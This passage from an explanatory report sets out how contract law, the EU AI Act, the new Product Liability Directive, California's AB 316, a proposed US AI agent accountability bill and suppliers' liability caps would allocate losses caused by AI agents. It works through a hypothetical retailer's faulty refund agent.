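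Most of the group thought that, with some adaptation, contract and negligence law could deal with many cases involving AI agents. They also agreed that proving a claim would often be slow and expensive, especially for consumers. They did not agree on strict liability. The members included employees of AI companies that would have to pay under some of these rules. IMDA made no recommendation.

The group left three questions for further study:

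1. **Who should do what along the chain of suppliers?** The group suggested that model developers might deal with general risks and deployers with those of a particular use. Standard disclosures would help each party know what the one before it had done.
2. **How can the law help people with little bargaining power?** Options include a cheaper forum for disputes, duties to keep records, and presumptions that spare a claimant from proving what only the company can know.
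3. **Who bears a loss that nobody could have foreseen?** Relevant factors include what the suppliers disclosed, whether it was reasonable to rely on the agent, who has insurance, and who benefits from the agent.

### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, who use one in their work. The duties most relevant here apply only to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess a person's credit.

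Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Depending on the circumstances, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop it.

Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep any logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to believe the system presents a risk, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use.

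Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A retailer that reconfigured its refund agent to assess customers' credit could therefore take on a provider's duties. The original provider would then have to cooperate and share information, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The article also requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs from them.

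The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties in areas such as hiring and credit, and 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The refund agent probably would not count as high-risk, because the Act's list of high-risk uses does not include settling delivery complaints.

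Regulators can fine a company that breaks these rules, but the Act does not give an injured person a claim for compensation. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault easier to prove in claims about AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Victims therefore depend on national law and the EU's rules for defective products.

### The new Product Liability Directive

The new Product Liability Directive covers products that companies place on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that customers use over the internet. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but does not have to prove negligence.

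Only individuals (natural persons) can claim for their own losses. The directive covers death, personal injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, unless the property is used exclusively for professional purposes, and the destruction or corruption of data, unless the data is used for professional purposes. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself. Purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy are not grounds for a claim on their own.

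Liability falls first on the manufacturer, which for an AI agent would usually be the system provider. The maker of a defective component, such as the underlying model, can also be liable, and the victim can claim the full amount from either. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the victim can turn to the importer or certain others in the supply chain. A company that only uses the agent is not liable under the directive, though it may be under national law.

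The directive partly solves the problem of proof that troubled IMDA's group. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, and it must presume a defect if the company refuses. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

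In Alice's case, the people whose documents leaked would probably recover little under the directive. Identity theft mostly causes financial loss, and exposing a document does not destroy or corrupt it. Z could not claim at all, because it is a company.

### California removes one defence

Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill added this rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46, in force since 1 January 2026.

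The section creates no new liability. A plaintiff must still prove negligence or some other wrong, and the defendant may still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The law firm Baker Botts therefore calls the prohibition narrow but targeted.

A company cannot defend itself in a Californian court by saying that its AI agent acted by itself, but this rule may be narrower in practice than it sounds. The company can still argue that no reasonable company would have expected what the agent did, and the same facts may support both arguments. To win with the permitted argument, however, the company has to show what it knew and what it tested, whereas the barred one would have let it talk only about the agent.

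### A bill about hacking

The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, generally requires intentional access to a computer without authorisation. A company that did not know what its agent was doing may not have had that intention. Dickinson Wright reports that a nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, is testing California's similar law by suing OpenAI, which is contesting the suit.

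On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act to close this gap. According to MeriTalk, the bill would make an operator liable if it knowingly ran an AI agent that recklessly caused hacking damage or loss. A developer would be liable, under both criminal and civil law, if it knew or had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place. The federal and state attorneys general could also sue to stop an operator or developer.

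The test for operators is oddly worded in this summary, because recklessness normally means that a person knew of a risk and ignored it, and here the agent seems to be the reckless one. Hawley's own description, in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, makes more sense, because he wants to make users liable "when they deploy the agents in a reckless way". If courts read the bill that way, an operator who took sensible precautions would not be liable even if its agent acted recklessly.

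The test for developers is stricter in one respect, because "had reason to know" does not require actual knowledge. Few developers of leading models could deny knowing that their models can hack, because they measure this ability before release. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable. Murphy has said that the bill could send the heads of AI companies to prison, which is a severe penalty under a standard that resembles negligence.

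The bill had not passed when Dickinson Wright reviewed it on 9 November, and its prospects are uncertain. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley as at odds with much of his party and the White House. President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. A week after the announcement, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on Representative Lori Trahan's separate draft, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers.

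Neither of the Hawley and Murphy bill's tests would help the retailer, because the refund agent hacked nothing.

### What suppliers' contracts provide

Legislators are trying to move liability towards developers, but suppliers' contracts shift it to customers. Dickinson Wright quotes the updated commercial terms of a large provider it does not name, which make a business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. The description fits Meta. National Law Review's *Meta's New Commercial Terms* reports that the terms taking effect on 30 October 2026 place responsibility for AI errors entirely on customers. A business accepts these terms by continuing to use Meta's products and can refuse them only by ceasing to use those products.

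Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* make customers responsible for all activity under their account and for judging whether the model's output suits their purpose, including whether a human should review it. Anthropic supplies the service "as is" and does not promise that the output is accurate. Neither side can claim damages from the other for lost profits or lost data, and each side's total liability is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. For trial versions, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* limit Anthropic's liability to those fees or $1,000, whichever is less.

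The terms also contain indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal costs and damages. Anthropic will defend a customer against claims that its authorised use of the service infringes intellectual property. The customer will defend Anthropic against claims about the data it supplied or its breaches of the usage policy. Neither promise covers losses from an agent paying the wrong people. Reworked finds that the terms at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google are generally similar. They do not guarantee accuracy, and they typically cap damages at a year's fees.

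When each contract in a supply chain has such a cap, the share of a loss that can be recovered can shrink at each step. The retailer pays the software firm £12,000 a year. Suppose the firm pays its model developer £40,000 a year, and both contracts limit liability to twelve months' fees. If none of the 500 customers had returned the money, the retailer could have recovered at most £12,000 of its £95,000. Because 460 of them did, it loses only £7,600 plus staff time, so the cap might not matter. But if a faulty model update cost all 100 of the firm's customers £95,000 each, the firm could owe them £1.2 million and recover no more than £40,000 from the developer, even if the developer was entirely at fault.

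A supplier has a fair argument for some limit on its liability. It may earn a few pounds from a task on which its customer has risked thousands, and it cannot see how much is at risk. A low cap also gives the customer a reason to set a spending limit. But it weakens the supplier's reason to be careful, and a small retailer cannot negotiate a higher cap.

Courts do not enforce every such clause. In the UK, a disclaimer between businesses has to be specific enough to pass the reasonableness test in the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 (EM Law, 2026). Singapore has a version of the same Act. Hogan Lovells, reviewing the IMDA paper, says broad disclaimers that push every risk onto users may fail if challenged. In the United States, a 2025 Senate bill, the *AI LEAD Act*, includes a title on "unconscionable liability limitations".

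### Why these contracts do not bind the customer

A contract generally binds only the people who made it, a principle lawyers call privity. If the retailer signed terms making it "solely responsible" for the agent, it gave up some of its own claims against the software firm. The overdrawn customer never agreed to those terms, so they do not waive any claims the customer may have against the firm.

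In practice, the customer claims from whoever is liable to them, and that company then uses its contracts to recover what it can. If the retailer had promised to indemnify the firm, the customer could still sue the firm, and the retailer would reimburse the firm afterwards if it could still afford to.

The retailer could try to limit its liability in its own terms of sale, which the customer did accept, but consumer law restricts such terms. Under the Product Liability Directive, no contract can reduce a manufacturer's liability to the injured person.

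Contracts between companies can still affect outsiders indirectly. If a cap on the developer's liability leaves a small software firm paying for the developer's mistakes, the firm may go bankrupt, and a victim with a good claim against it will then get little. Disclaimers may also influence what a court thinks each company had a duty to do. IMDA's group worried that if every supplier disclaims the same risk, it will end up with whoever has no contract to pass it on.

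### The refunds in California and in the EU

If the retailer were in California and a customer sued it over the overdraft charge, it could not argue in its defence that the agent had issued the refund autonomously. Arguing that the second charge harmed the customer, rather than the refund, would strengthen the customer's case, because somebody at the retailer decided to make that charge without warning.

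The customer would find it harder to sue the software firm. The firm could not blame the agent's autonomy either, but it could argue that it had no reason to expect the retailer to charge people again without telling them. It could also present evidence that the retailer was itself at fault. The customer lost only money, and American courts are generally reluctant to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, especially between strangers.

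If the retailer sued the firm over the ten-day rule, the firm would again be unable to defend itself by arguing that the AI system acted autonomously. It would probably rely on its contract, including any cap on liability, and on the retailer's failure to limit the night's total.

In an EU country, the new directive would not help the retailer or the customer, even if the firm had first supplied the agent after 9 December 2026. The directive compensates only natural persons, which excludes the retailer because it is a company. It also does not cover purely financial losses, which include both the retailer's loss and the customer's overdraft charge. Both would have to rely on national contract and negligence law.

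The result would be different if the retailer also printed photographs and a defect in the agent caused it to delete family pictures that a customer had uploaded. The customer could claim compensation from the software firm without proving negligence, and the firm's contract with the retailer could not prevent this. The amount would depend on what the customer had lost, so a customer who had kept copies would probably receive little or nothing.
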